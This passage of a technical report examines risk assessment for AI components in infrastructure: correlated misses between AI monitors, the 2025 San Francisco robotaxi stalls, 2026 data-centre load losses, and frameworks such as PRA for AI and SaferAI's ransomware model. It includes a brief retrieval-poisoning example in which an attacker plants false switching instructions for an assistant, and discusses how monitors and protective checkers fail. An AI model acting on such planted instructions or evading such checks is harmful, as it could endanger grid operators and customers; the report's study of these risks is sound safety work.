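| Independence | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
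| Students' programs | 0.02 | 0.0034 | 0.000034 |
| AI-written programs | 0.15 | 0.0093 | 0.000093 |
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 0.41 | 0.021 | 0.00021 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.78 | 0.039 | 0.00039 |

An undetected error is more than ten times as likely with the highest beta factor as with the lowest non-zero one. None of these values comes from a control room. A beta factor depends on the mix of demands as well as on the components, as in the storm example, and a card game has a different mix from a power grid. Monitors also have a different task, because they must spot errors in another system's output. Nearly all the evidence is about language models, while many grid forecasts come from other kinds of model.

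The tests still help rule out bad assumptions. Two copies of one model should count as little more than one monitor until someone measures otherwise. Using different models helps, but not enough to justify assuming independence. More accurate monitors could have a larger share of their errors in common, because in the Hanabi experiment the share of errors that all copies made rose as the models improved. That trend comes from five models on one task, so it is a reason for caution but not a basis for a numerical estimate.

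A direct measurement would start with errors that the ten functions really made. Engineers would show each error to both monitors separately and record whether each one caught it. If both monitors miss b errors, and each also misses a₁ or a₂ errors that the other catches, then

beta factor ≈ 2b/(2b + a₁ + a₂).

This slightly overstates the beta factor because it includes misses that coincide by chance. If each monitor missed about 100 of 2,000 errors and the true beta factor were 0.2, both monitors would miss about 23 errors. If the monitors failed independently, both would miss about 5.

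Collecting 2,000 real errors would take about 23 years at one demand an hour, because at least one function fails on only about 1 per cent of demands. Replaying ten years of hourly records through the current functions would produce about 870 errors, of which both monitors would miss about 10 with a beta factor of 0.2 and about 2 if they were independent. About 10 joint misses would be enough to reject independence, but too few to estimate the beta factor precisely. Many of the errors could come from the same few storms, so engineers should count storms as well as hours. They would also have to exclude the models' training data from the replay, because a model may do unusually well on events it was trained on.

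A second replay, in which each monitor can read the other's output, would show whether misses spread between them. If both monitors miss more errors when connected than when separate, the utility has a reason to keep them separate. Showing each error to the same monitor several times would distinguish errors it sometimes misses from errors it always misses. If most of its misses are errors it always misses, adding another copy of that monitor would provide almost no protection.

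## Failures seen in infrastructure already in use

Operating records can reveal links between components that nobody thought to test. A 2025 blackout in San Francisco and a 2026 line fault in Northern Virginia left enough records to reconstruct what happened. In both events, most of the equipment worked as designed, but problems arose because many similar machines responded to one disturbance at once.

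### Driverless taxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis there. Its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant, a person who confirms that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator this sequence:

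- **Noon:** Vehicles detect the first dark signals and cross them without notable trouble for several hours.
- **3 pm:** Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume. Answers slow down, and some vehicles stay stopped at intersections.
- **5.55 pm:** Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park the vehicles or bring them back.

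Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the county transportation authority, SFCTA, reported after a city hearing that at least three of them obstructed emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

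A small fault tree for one vehicle looks like this:

- Top event: a vehicle blocks traffic at a dark signal (AND gate)
  - The vehicle stops and requests confirmation
  - No assistant answers in time (OR gate)
    - A lost connection or a slow assistant delays the answer
    - More requests arrive than the staff can handle

On an ordinary day, the two inputs to the AND gate are close to independent, but the blackout made both more likely. It placed more demands on the assistants, the vehicles' shared backup, than they could handle. This differs from the usual common-cause failure because the outage didn't break the vehicles or disable the assistants.

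A queue can fail this way suddenly. If 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. They keep up at 2,000 an hour, but at 3,000 the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 15 minutes. This would fit an afternoon without notable trouble followed by a shutdown within an hour of the surge. Waymo's real limit is unknown. It has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but declined to tell the city its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

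Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Those successes were poor evidence about a large outage, because a vehicle's chance of getting a prompt answer depends on how many other vehicles are sending requests at the same time. A failure rate measured with a small fleet or in a small outage therefore doesn't apply to a larger one.

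An average stall rate would also have hidden the problem. Suppose a vehicle normally requests confirmation at 1 intersection in 1,000 and 1 request in 100 gets a late answer, so it stalls at 1 intersection in 100,000. In a large blackout, suppose it requests confirmation at 1 intersection in 5 and half the answers are late, so it stalls at 1 in 10. If such blackouts take up one hour in 10,000, or roughly one hour a year, the average rate only doubles, to 2 in 100,000. But half of the year's stalls happen in that hour, when ambulances most need clear streets. An analyst would do better to choose a top event for the whole fleet, such as 50 vehicles blocking traffic at once.

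Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that vehicles in a marked region no longer need to contact an assistant at dark signals. This relieves the overloaded branch of the tree, but it also removes a human check that could prevent a collision when a vehicle misjudges a dark intersection. Whether this is a good trade depends on how often an assistant's answer differed from what the vehicle would have done alone, and Waymo's filing gives no figure for that.

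Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told The Business Journal (2025) that this did not look like a software failure in the cars themselves. On that view, the AI component worked and the design around it was at fault. The event may also count partly as an AI failure. If the vehicles can now cross dark signals without requesting help, many of their requests that evening were probably false alarms. One false alarm takes an assistant a few seconds to handle, but hundreds at once can stop traffic. An assessor who counted only unsafe manoeuvres would have missed these false alarms.

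### Stoppages, not vehicles

SFCTA's summary of the hearing reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure almost certainly counts stops rather than vehicles. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, but only 829 of its vehicles drove there during those hours. Even if all of them stopped, they averaged nearly two stops each.

The count of 1,593 also includes stops unrelated to a dark signal, such as waiting in a traffic jam or behind another stationary car. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which is consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 retrievals, or 4 per cent. Waymo has an interest in making the event look small, but the limit of 829 doesn't depend on how anyone classifies a stop.

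Waymo's filing doesn't separate the stops at dark signals from the others, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate per signal. Dividing the 1,593 stops by the 7,000 dark signals gives 23 per cent, but this is not a failure rate, because many stops happened elsewhere and a vehicle that waited three minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it could appear in both counts.

### Data centres that left the grid

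Northern Virginia has two large clusters of data centres, with maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. At 7.56 am on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled loose on a 230-kilovolt line in the area and caused a short circuit. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM, the regional grid operator, and Dominion, the local utility. Protective equipment disconnected the line within about 0.05 seconds, as it should. It then tried several times to reconnect the line, which is standard practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every retry caused another dip in voltage.

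On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a permanent fault, and the area lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, investigated. Its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes most of the loss to data-centre controls that count voltage dips. Typically, after three dips in a minute, the site switches to its backup supply and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand.

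The two timelines are strikingly alike.

| Seconds after the first dip | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Fault and first retry | Fault and first retry |
| 16 | Retry; about 1,260 MW leaves | Retry |
| 21 | Retry | Retry |
| 24 | | 2,970 MW leaves |
| 76 | Retry | Retry |
| 81 to 82 | Last retry | Last retry |
| 91 | | 1,099 MW leaves |

The retries were timed almost identically in both years. In 2024, the main loss coincided with the third dip. In 2026, Dominion's timeline places the main loss eight seconds after the retry that should have caused the third dip. The same counting schemes may therefore have contributed, but the preliminary findings give the likely cause only as the data centres' response to abnormal voltage.

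The second wave, a loss of a further 1,099 MW, had a different trigger, which PJM identifies as high voltage. The voltage rose because the network was suddenly carrying less power after the first data centres disconnected. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but total demand on PJM's system fell by only 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Some load may have returned between the waves, or demand elsewhere may have risen. Operators brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

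The fault tree has one branch for each wave:

- Top event: the grid loses about 3,800 MW of demand within two minutes (AND gate)
  - The first group of data centres disconnects (AND gate)
    - A line fault and the retries cause several voltage dips
    - Many sites have settings that respond to such dips
  - The second group disconnects (AND gate)
    - Voltage rises because the first group has left
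    - Many sites have settings that respond to high voltage

The cause was similar protection settings, not an error by an AI model. The equipment that moved these data centres to backup power follows thresholds and counters that people chose, so the event provides no evidence about how often a trained model is wrong. It is relevant to AI components because a utility that installs copies of one model in many places creates the same kind of dependence between failures.

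Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Each data centre's settings protected its own computers, and switching to batteries has almost no downside for the data centre. But the industry had copied its designs across campuses, so thousands of devices reacted together. Savalia's account is more credible because he is criticising his own industry.

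Dominion's estimate of the load lost, 3,869 MW, is about 60 per cent of the two clusters' combined maximum. To see how much the loss depends on shared settings, suppose there are 160 sites of 40 MW each, and each site disconnects on 1 cleared fault in 100. If the sites respond independently, a fault removes 64 MW on average, and fewer than 1 fault in 500 removes more than 240 MW. If all the sites have identical settings and are exposed to the same voltage dip, one fault in 100 removes all 6,400 MW and the rest remove nothing. The average loss is 64 MW in both cases, so a planner who knew only each site's failure rate couldn't tell which case applied.

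### NERC's response

Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) says that planning studies had not predicted such losses in the events NERC had analysed since 2022. Planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large generator, not of a large group of customers. They also had reason to worry about a relay failing to clear a fault, but here the relays worked.

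That explains the surprise in July 2024 better than the one in July 2026. PJM counts another event of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025, a month after NERC published its review. Utility Dive, citing NERC, gives 1,800 MW for what appears to be the same event. By 2026 this was a known failure path that nobody had fixed, much like the foam strikes before the loss of Columbia.

NERC first relied on recommendations, sending utilities an alert in September 2025. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven actions. Planners should collect each data centre's protection settings and look for faults that could make many sites disconnect at the same time. They should also work with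 utilities to prevent such losses after ordinary, correctly cleared faults. Utilities had to report their progress by 3 August, but the actions are not binding. The Virginia event came 12 days before that deadline.

Six days before the event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file its first binding standards for these loads by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further standards by March 2027 (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The first standards will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must stay connected through, but Wharton expects that requirement in 2027. PJM has separately proposed that data centres stay connected through correctly cleared faults (PJM, 2026). Patel reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) that NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November.

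A minimum requirement should make these events rarer, but it could leave the dependence in place. If most owners set their equipment exactly at the minimum, a dip slightly worse than the standard covers would disconnect all of that equipment. Planners would still need to know the actual settings, and some variation among them would help keep the equipment from disconnecting all at once.

### Incident counts and missing demands

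An incident is good evidence that a failure path exists, and a detailed incident report can show how strongly components depend on one another. Calculating a failure probability also requires the number of demands, including those that caused no trouble. For data centres, a demand is a voltage dip that a site should ride through.

Published counts of load losses mostly omit the number of faults that could have caused them. NERC's 2026 report lists two losses of data-centre load above 1,000 MW during 2025 and many above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. The Union of Concerned Scientists counts 26 load losses in Texas over two years. If there were 260 faults in that time, 10 per cent of them caused a loss, but if there were 26,000, the figure is 0.1 per cent.

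Dividing by time instead of demands doesn't solve the problem. PJM's three large events in just over two years suggest a rate of about 1.5 a year, but the count starts on the day of the first event, which inflates the rate. Data-centre load also grew over the period, so the early months are weak evidence about the current rate. Even if conditions had been constant, three events would be consistent with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 events over the same period, at 95 per cent confidence.

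Companies may also disagree about what counts as a failure. When a data centre switches to batteries and keeps computing, its own log shows a success, as Savalia points out, but the grid operator sees lost load. A database that collected only the data centres' reports of equipment failure could have missed all three events.

Fault recorders could supply the missing count of voltage dips that data centres ride through. The actions in NERC's May alert include installing these recorders at data centres, with continuous recording at low resolution and detailed recording when triggered. The trigger should be the voltage dip rather than the disconnection, so that the recorder also captures dips that don't disconnect the site. According to PJM (2026), one of NERC's draft standards covers monitoring data for the analysis of disturbances. If utilities kept that data only for events that somebody investigates,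 the dips that sites rode through would again be left out of the count.

Records from several sites would let engineers estimate how dependent the sites' failures are, as well as how often each site fails. Suppose 200 dips reach two data centres, and each disconnects on 10 of them, including 8 on which both disconnect. Each site's failure rate is 5 per cent. If the sites failed independently, they would disconnect together about once in 400 dips. Applied to these counts, the formula used for the two monitors' misses gives an estimated beta factor of 16/(16 + 2 + 2), or 0.8. Engineers should also group the dips by depth and duration, since a site that rides through 190 shallow dips may still fail on every deep one.

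The grid already has examples of this kind of reporting. NERC's *State of Reliability Overview* (2025) tracks the rate at which protective equipment operates incorrectly, which requires counting operations as well as errors. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* draws on separate databases for generators, transmission lines and protection errors. A similar database for AI components would need to record the software version and operating conditions with each demand.

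For driverless taxis, the useful data are the number of dark signals that vehicles reach, the number of requests they send and the time each answer takes. California already collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats its routine figures as confidential and at first withheld the December figure too. The company objects that only an expert review of each stop can show whether the vehicle needed help. That is a fair criticism of the raw count, but a regulator could have experts review a random sample. By reviewing 300 of the 1,593 stops, they could estimate the share that happened at dark signals to within about six percentage points.

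Waiting times would be useful even when no vehicle gets stuck, because a lengthening queue can be an accident precursor. If the longest wait for an assistant rises from 10 seconds in one small outage to 60 in the next, the company can tell that it is nearing its limit before vehicles block the streets.

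## Proposed ways to adapt risk assessment to AI

A utility deciding whether to install an AI component does not yet have operating records like those from San Francisco and Virginia. It often has to estimate the risk from a few tests. Some researchers want to adapt PRA to work with so little data. Others would design the surrounding system so that the AI component's failure rate matters less.

### Searching for hazards by aspect

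A nuclear analyst can start from a long list of known disturbances and from failure rates for pumps and valves. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that general-purpose AI offers no such starting point, because nobody can divide a trained model into parts with known failure rates, and retraining can change how it fails. The paper's framework, PRA for AI, replaces the list of disturbances with a systematic search. It is designed for harm to society from general-purpose models, a much wider subject than one component in a control room, but a utility could follow the same steps.

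Assessors search through four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, or what the system can do, such as planning
- domain knowledge, or what it knows about, such as cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and access it has
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and natural systems it could harm

Assessors take one aspect of an AI system at a time, hold the others fixed, and ask what new harm could occur if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. For example, a utility might ask what would change if a maintenance assistant could send switching commands instead of only drafting requests. For a more thorough assessment, assessors also examine pairs of aspects, which takes much longer because 20 aspects make 190 pairs.

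For each aspect, assessors consider harm from incompetence, where the system fails at its task, and harm from competence, where it succeeds in a harmful way. A fault tree built only from error rates omits the second kind. For example, it would have no event for a dispatch model that cuts costs as instructed but leaves the grid with too little reserve.

Assessors then trace a pathway from an aspect to a harm, working either forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards, as in a fault tree. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, an attacker plants a misleading document. The table adapts this example to a utility.

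| Part of the pathway | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | An assistant adds outside documents to its reference files |
| Hazard close to the source | An attacker plants a document with false switching instructions |
| Intermediate step | The assistant retrieves the document when an operator asks for advice |
| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or grows) | Deliberate exploitation by the attacker |
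| Hazard close to the harm | The operator disconnects the wrong line |
| Terminal aspect | The power supply, as customers lose electricity |

Splitting the pathway into steps lets assessors estimate each one separately. For misuse, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, the result is 0.001. This is the same calculation as for one path through an event tree.

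Assessors keep a log of their assumptions, the quality of their evidence, possible biases, and how much an estimate would change if a key assumption were wrong. If testers got past a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for example, an assessor would record that result as partial evidence and explain how the test conditions differed from real use, rather than simply entering 0.3 for that step.

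### Bands instead of exact probabilities

PRA for AI keeps much of nuclear practice, including event trees, fault trees, expert judgement and written justification. The main change to the arithmetic is that assessors choose from broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. The bands form nine likelihood levels, most spanning a factor of ten, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Six severity levels run from at least one death to at least 500 million deaths, with equivalents in money, jobs and environmental damage. Wisakanto and colleagues set the thresholds for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding the results, so 21, 21 × 34 = 714 and 714 × 55 = 39,270 become 20, 700 and 40,000.

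A lookup table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose the ten-function system faces one demand an hour and 1 in 1,000 undetected errors causes a blackout that does $200 million of damage (severity level 2).

| Assumption about the monitors | Chance of such a blackout in a year | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 4,600 | 5 | 3 |
| Beta factor of 0.78, as for copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 in 290 | 6 | 4 |

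A roughly 16-fold difference in risk moves the result by one level. That may be reasonable when nobody knows the beta factor, but expected deaths can differ by much more between two systems at the same level. Risk level 4 includes both a 1 in 100 chance of one death (0.01 expected deaths) and a 1 in 10,000 chance of nearly 3.5 million deaths (about 350 expected deaths), a 35,000-fold difference.

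Another change makes the method weaker for systems that can fail in many ways. A nuclear PRA adds up the frequencies of all scenarios that end in core damage. In PRA for AI, the summary report card shows only the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of aspects. Suppose that assessors find 100 separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing $200 million of damage within a year. Each scenario has risk level 3, so the report card shows level 3. But the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 20, which would put the system at level 5.

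Wisakanto and colleagues take the maximum across scenarios so that milder ones can't dilute a severe one. This is a good reason not to average, but adding the probabilities would avoid dilution too. A second output counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, so a careful reader can do the addition. If 100 independent scenarios each have a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the probability that at least one occurs is between about 1 and 10 per cent.

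### Whether assessors would agree

Two teams that assess the same system should reach similar risk levels. To help with this, PRA for AI includes tools such as reference examples for every level and a procedure for disagreements. Team members first make separate estimates. If these differ widely, the members compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the team then uses the highest remaining one.

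Using the highest estimate protects against complacency but makes results harder to compare. Adding an assessor to a team can raise the final figure but can't lower it, so a team of eight will tend to report more risk than a team of two, even if their members are equally good judges.

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether assessors using the framework agree with each other. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed it during its development and liked how it breaks down scenarios, but their feedback doesn't show that it produces consistent results. Wisakanto and colleagues leave measuring consistency to future studies and concede that risk levels may not be perfectly reproducible. On the project's website, however, PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* states that the written assumptions improve reliability and reproducibility. These assumptions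 should make it easier to find out why two teams disagree, but whether they make disagreement less common would have to be tested. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* describes the accompanying workbook as an alpha version from November 2024.

In a fairly simple trial, several teams could independently assess the same AI component from the same documents. Researchers could then compare the scenarios each team listed and the levels it assigned to them. The teams would need a better method of finding scenarios if their lists differed, and better evidence or more clearly defined levels if they rated the same scenarios differently.

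### Joining scenarios to estimates

SaferAI, a research organisation, stays closer to conventional PRA. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm, together with estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They object that AI developers mostly measure only what models can do. A model's score on a hacking test is an input to a risk estimate, but it doesn't show how many attackers would use the model or how well their targets are defended.

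Touzet and colleagues recommend established methods for the scenarios, including fault trees, event trees and STPA. An event tree might start with the release of a model that can write convincing phishing messages. Its branches then cover whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attackers reach critical infrastructure. A fault tree can give the probability that a defence fails, and its minimal cut sets show which estimates deserve the most effort.

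When no data exist, estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to give calibrated probabilities, choosing people with different backgrounds, and using several anonymous rounds so that a dominant personality can't sway the group. Analysts then use Bayesian methods to update the estimates as test results arrive, and Bayesian networks and copulas to represent the dependence between steps.

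Monte Carlo simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the final result by repeatedly drawing a possible value for each input. In a version of the ten-function example small enough to fit in a table, an analyst thinks that each function fails on either 1 demand in 1,000 or 1 in 100, that the monitors' beta factor is either 0 or 0.2, and that all four combinations are equally likely.

| Failure rate of each function | Beta factor | Top event per demand |
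|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0.000025 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.00024 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.0011 |

The average is 0.00037, about 15 times the figure in the first row, and three-quarters of it comes from the last row. An analyst who reports only the average hides its heavy dependence on this one pessimistic combination. Touzet and colleagues therefore favour showing a family of risk curves for the most important decisions, so that readers can see how much the result depends on unknowns.

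Their paper reviews methods but doesn't test them on an AI system. They acknowledge that a simulation with poor inputs gives poor results, and that an analyst who draws the wrong arrows in a Bayesian network may have trouble detecting the mistake.

### A worked model of ransomware attacks

SaferAI has applied the approach to criminals and governments that use AI for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, built by following the six steps in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The models estimate harm from people who misuse AI rather than from AI components that fail, but they are still relevant to infrastructure because the ten-function tree has no branch for an attack.

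Murray and colleagues gave human experts one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. It calculates the expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

If 100 attackers each made 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeeded and each success caused $200,000 of damage, businesses would lose $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 50 per cent, the damage would be about five times as high. The probability of success is the product of the conditional probabilities of the steps an attack requires. Murray and colleagues took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

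The researchers first estimated the risk without AI from police, government and industry data. To estimate the effect of AI, they ranked the tasks in two computer-security test sets, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. Experts then estimated the value of each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range.

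The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them. Some of the answers show how hard estimating was. One expert estimated that a factor's value with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently having ignored the latter. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and this disagreement grew as the tasks got harder.

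Each run of the simulation uses one randomly chosen expert's answers for all the factors, because an expert who is too pessimistic about one factor may be too pessimistic about the others. This can widen the range of results. Suppose the estimate for each of four factors could be three times too high or too low. The product could typically be wrong by a factor of about 9 if the errors are independent, since they partly cancel, but by a factor of 81 if they all go the same way.

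The results varied widely. The average risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of very bad outcomes dominated it. If the values followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed quantities, the top of the 90 per cent range would be at least 85 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their figures for the best AI at the time date from October 2025, so they describe models that are now more than a year old.

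For the other eight models, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give estimates as five different experts. Two of the eight cover sabotage at infrastructure facilities, in which skilled attackers move from a facility's office network to its control equipment. Only the ransomware model provides a direct check against people. There, the AI's probabilities were on average within 6 per cent of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The AI's and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

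The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. This agreement is not a reason to trust them more, because copies of one model tend to share errors, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found for numerical estimates. One human expert checked whether the AI's values were plausible, which could catch an absurd figure but not a moderate bias across all of them.

Some of the results probably come from the way the AI expressed uncertainty. Two of the nine models show less risk when attackers use current AI than when they use none. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI's view that unreliable tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to its ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. For quantities, the simulation uses the formula

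average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6.

With a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a highest value of 21, the weighted average is 5. If the highest value drops to 3, the average falls to 2, which lowers the estimated risk by 60 per cent even though the best guess hasn't changed.

### The dispute over false precision

Results like these support a common objection to PRA for AI components, that a number built on guesses looks more reliable than it is. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) describe current industry methods as heavily dependent on subjective judgement. Touzet and colleagues favour numbers but warn that people give them too much weight, especially when they are precise. A figure can also lose its caveats as it moves from an analyst's report to a manager's slides.

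Defenders of quantification reply that deciding without numbers relies on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. An engineer who approves the ten-function system because undetected errors are "very unlikely" has assumed something about how often both monitors miss the same error. A colleague may agree with that wording but have in mind a probability 100 times higher. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing their estimates lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

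This reply is a good reason to write guesses down, but it doesn't make them accurate. The Space Shuttle managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure was falsely reassuring, but because it was a number, Feynman could compare it with the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and work out what the managers' figure implied.

Bands remove meaningless digits, but they create sharp boundaries where none exist. Probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0011 fall in different bands, even though they are closer together than 0.0011 and 0.009, which fall in the same one.

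Checking whether the decision changes within the plausible range is more useful. If each function fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and each monitor misses 5 per cent of errors, the ten-function system has about 0.2 undetected errors a year with independent monitors and about 4.4 if the monitors always miss the same errors. A utility that can accept one undetected error every 20 years should reject the design in either case, and one that can accept ten a year should approve it. If the limit is one a year, the decision depends on the beta factor, so the utility should measure the beta factor before spending money on any other estimate.

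### Protection around the AI component

Touzet and colleagues looked at five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations, and found that all of them combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which are safety rules that must hold in stated conditions regardless of the estimated probabilities. Current AI models are too opaque for engineers to guarantee much about their behaviour, but a separate system can provide the guarantee, much as Littlewood and Strigini recommended for software and Bye recommended for a learned tank controller.

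*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026), a PSAM 18 conference paper, develops this idea for AI in nuclear plants, ships and vehicles. Operability means meeting a fixed requirement, such as switching on the ventilation whenever the temperature exceeds 70 degrees, while functionality means achieving a purpose with some probability. To assess functionality, engineers would count an AI component's failures separately for each range of inputs.

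One proposal is to run deterministic systems, which Valiaveedu calls "Guardian Angels", in parallel with the AI component. The AI component stays in control while conditions are well understood. When the risk rises, a switch transfers control to conventional equipment, such as a reactor protection system or emergency diesel generators. Aviation has a similar method called run-time assurance, in which a separate safety monitor keeps an opaque controller within set limits.

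Valiaveedu argues that engineers should treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming that it fails independently of everything else. The paper gives no calculation or failure rates, but the ten-function system can show how much protection against such failures might help. Suppose the utility adds a checker that compares every dispatch instruction with fixed limits on voltage and line load. If an instruction would break a limit, the checker blocks it and switches to a conventional schedule. Suppose also that the checker fails independently of the AI functions, on 1 demand in 10,000, a rate engineers could support with about 30,000 failure-free tests. To be cautious, the next table treats every AI function failure as an unsafe instruction and ignores the two monitors.

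| Failure rate of each AI function | Unsafe instructions sent, per year | Unsafe instructions that get past the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 87 | One in 115 years |
| 1 in 100 | 838 | One in 12 years |
| Always wrong | 8,760 | One in 14 months |

Without the checker, the two monitors let an error through once every four to five years if they are independent, and more than three times a year if the beta factor is 0.78. With the checker, the utility needs only enough evidence to rule out a very high failure rate for the AI functions, not a precise estimate. A few hundred tests of each function without a failure can show that the rate is probably below 1 in 100.

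The checker's test record also stays valid for longer, because retraining an AI function doesn't change the checker's rules. Engineers would still have to make sure that the retrained function sends only the kinds of instruction that the checker's tests covered.

### Where the protection fails

The calculation assumes that the checker doesn't fail for the same reasons as the AI functions. Suppose 1 in 100 of the functions' errors comes from a faulty voltage reading, and the checker misses all of these errors because it uses the same reading. Unsafe instructions then get through about once in 14 months instead of once in 115 years. Testing the checker with correct readings would never reveal the problem. The checker therefore needs its own sensors, and preferably its own power supply and communication lines.

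A switch that relies on the AI component to recognise danger has a similar weakness. Valiaveedu gives the example of a ship's AI that mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up instead of turning away. A switch that waits for this AI to detect a hazard would not hand control to the conventional system.

The protection system also needs a safe state to switch to. A nuclear reactor can shut down, provided that its cooling continues, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand at every moment, and disconnecting customers is itself a harm. In the first row of the table, the checker intervenes about 87 times a year. If 1 in 100 switches to the conventional schedule goes wrong and cuts off customers, they lose power this way about 0.9 times a year, roughly 100 times as often as an unsafe instruction gets past the checker. The AI functions' failure rate then matters again, because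 it determines how often the utility has to use the fallback. Waymo's vehicles had the same problem in San Francisco, where stopping was cautious for one vehicle but blocked the streets when many did it.

Finally, a limit checker catches only errors that break a limit. If a forecast underestimates tomorrow evening's demand, the utility may start too few power plants, and every instruction can stay within its limits until the shortage arrives. If 1 in 10 of the 87 yearly errors is of this kind, about nine a year will get past even a perfect checker. Valiaveedu doesn't discuss shared inputs or systems without a safe fallback. To use the proposal on a grid, an engineer would have to solve both problems and keep the monitors, or something better, for errors that break no limit.

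### Safety cases

A safety case sets out an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its authors divide the main claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each, and look for "defeaters", conditions that would make the argument fail. For the protected ten-function system, part of it might look like this:

- Main claim: unsafe instructions rarely reach the equipment
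  - The limits cover every dangerous voltage and line load (evidence: an engineering study)
  - The checker fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000 (evidence: 30,000 clean tests)
  - The checker doesn't share inputs with the AI functions (evidence: wiring diagrams and an inspection)
  - The conventional schedule is safe to switch to at any time (evidence: drills and simulations)

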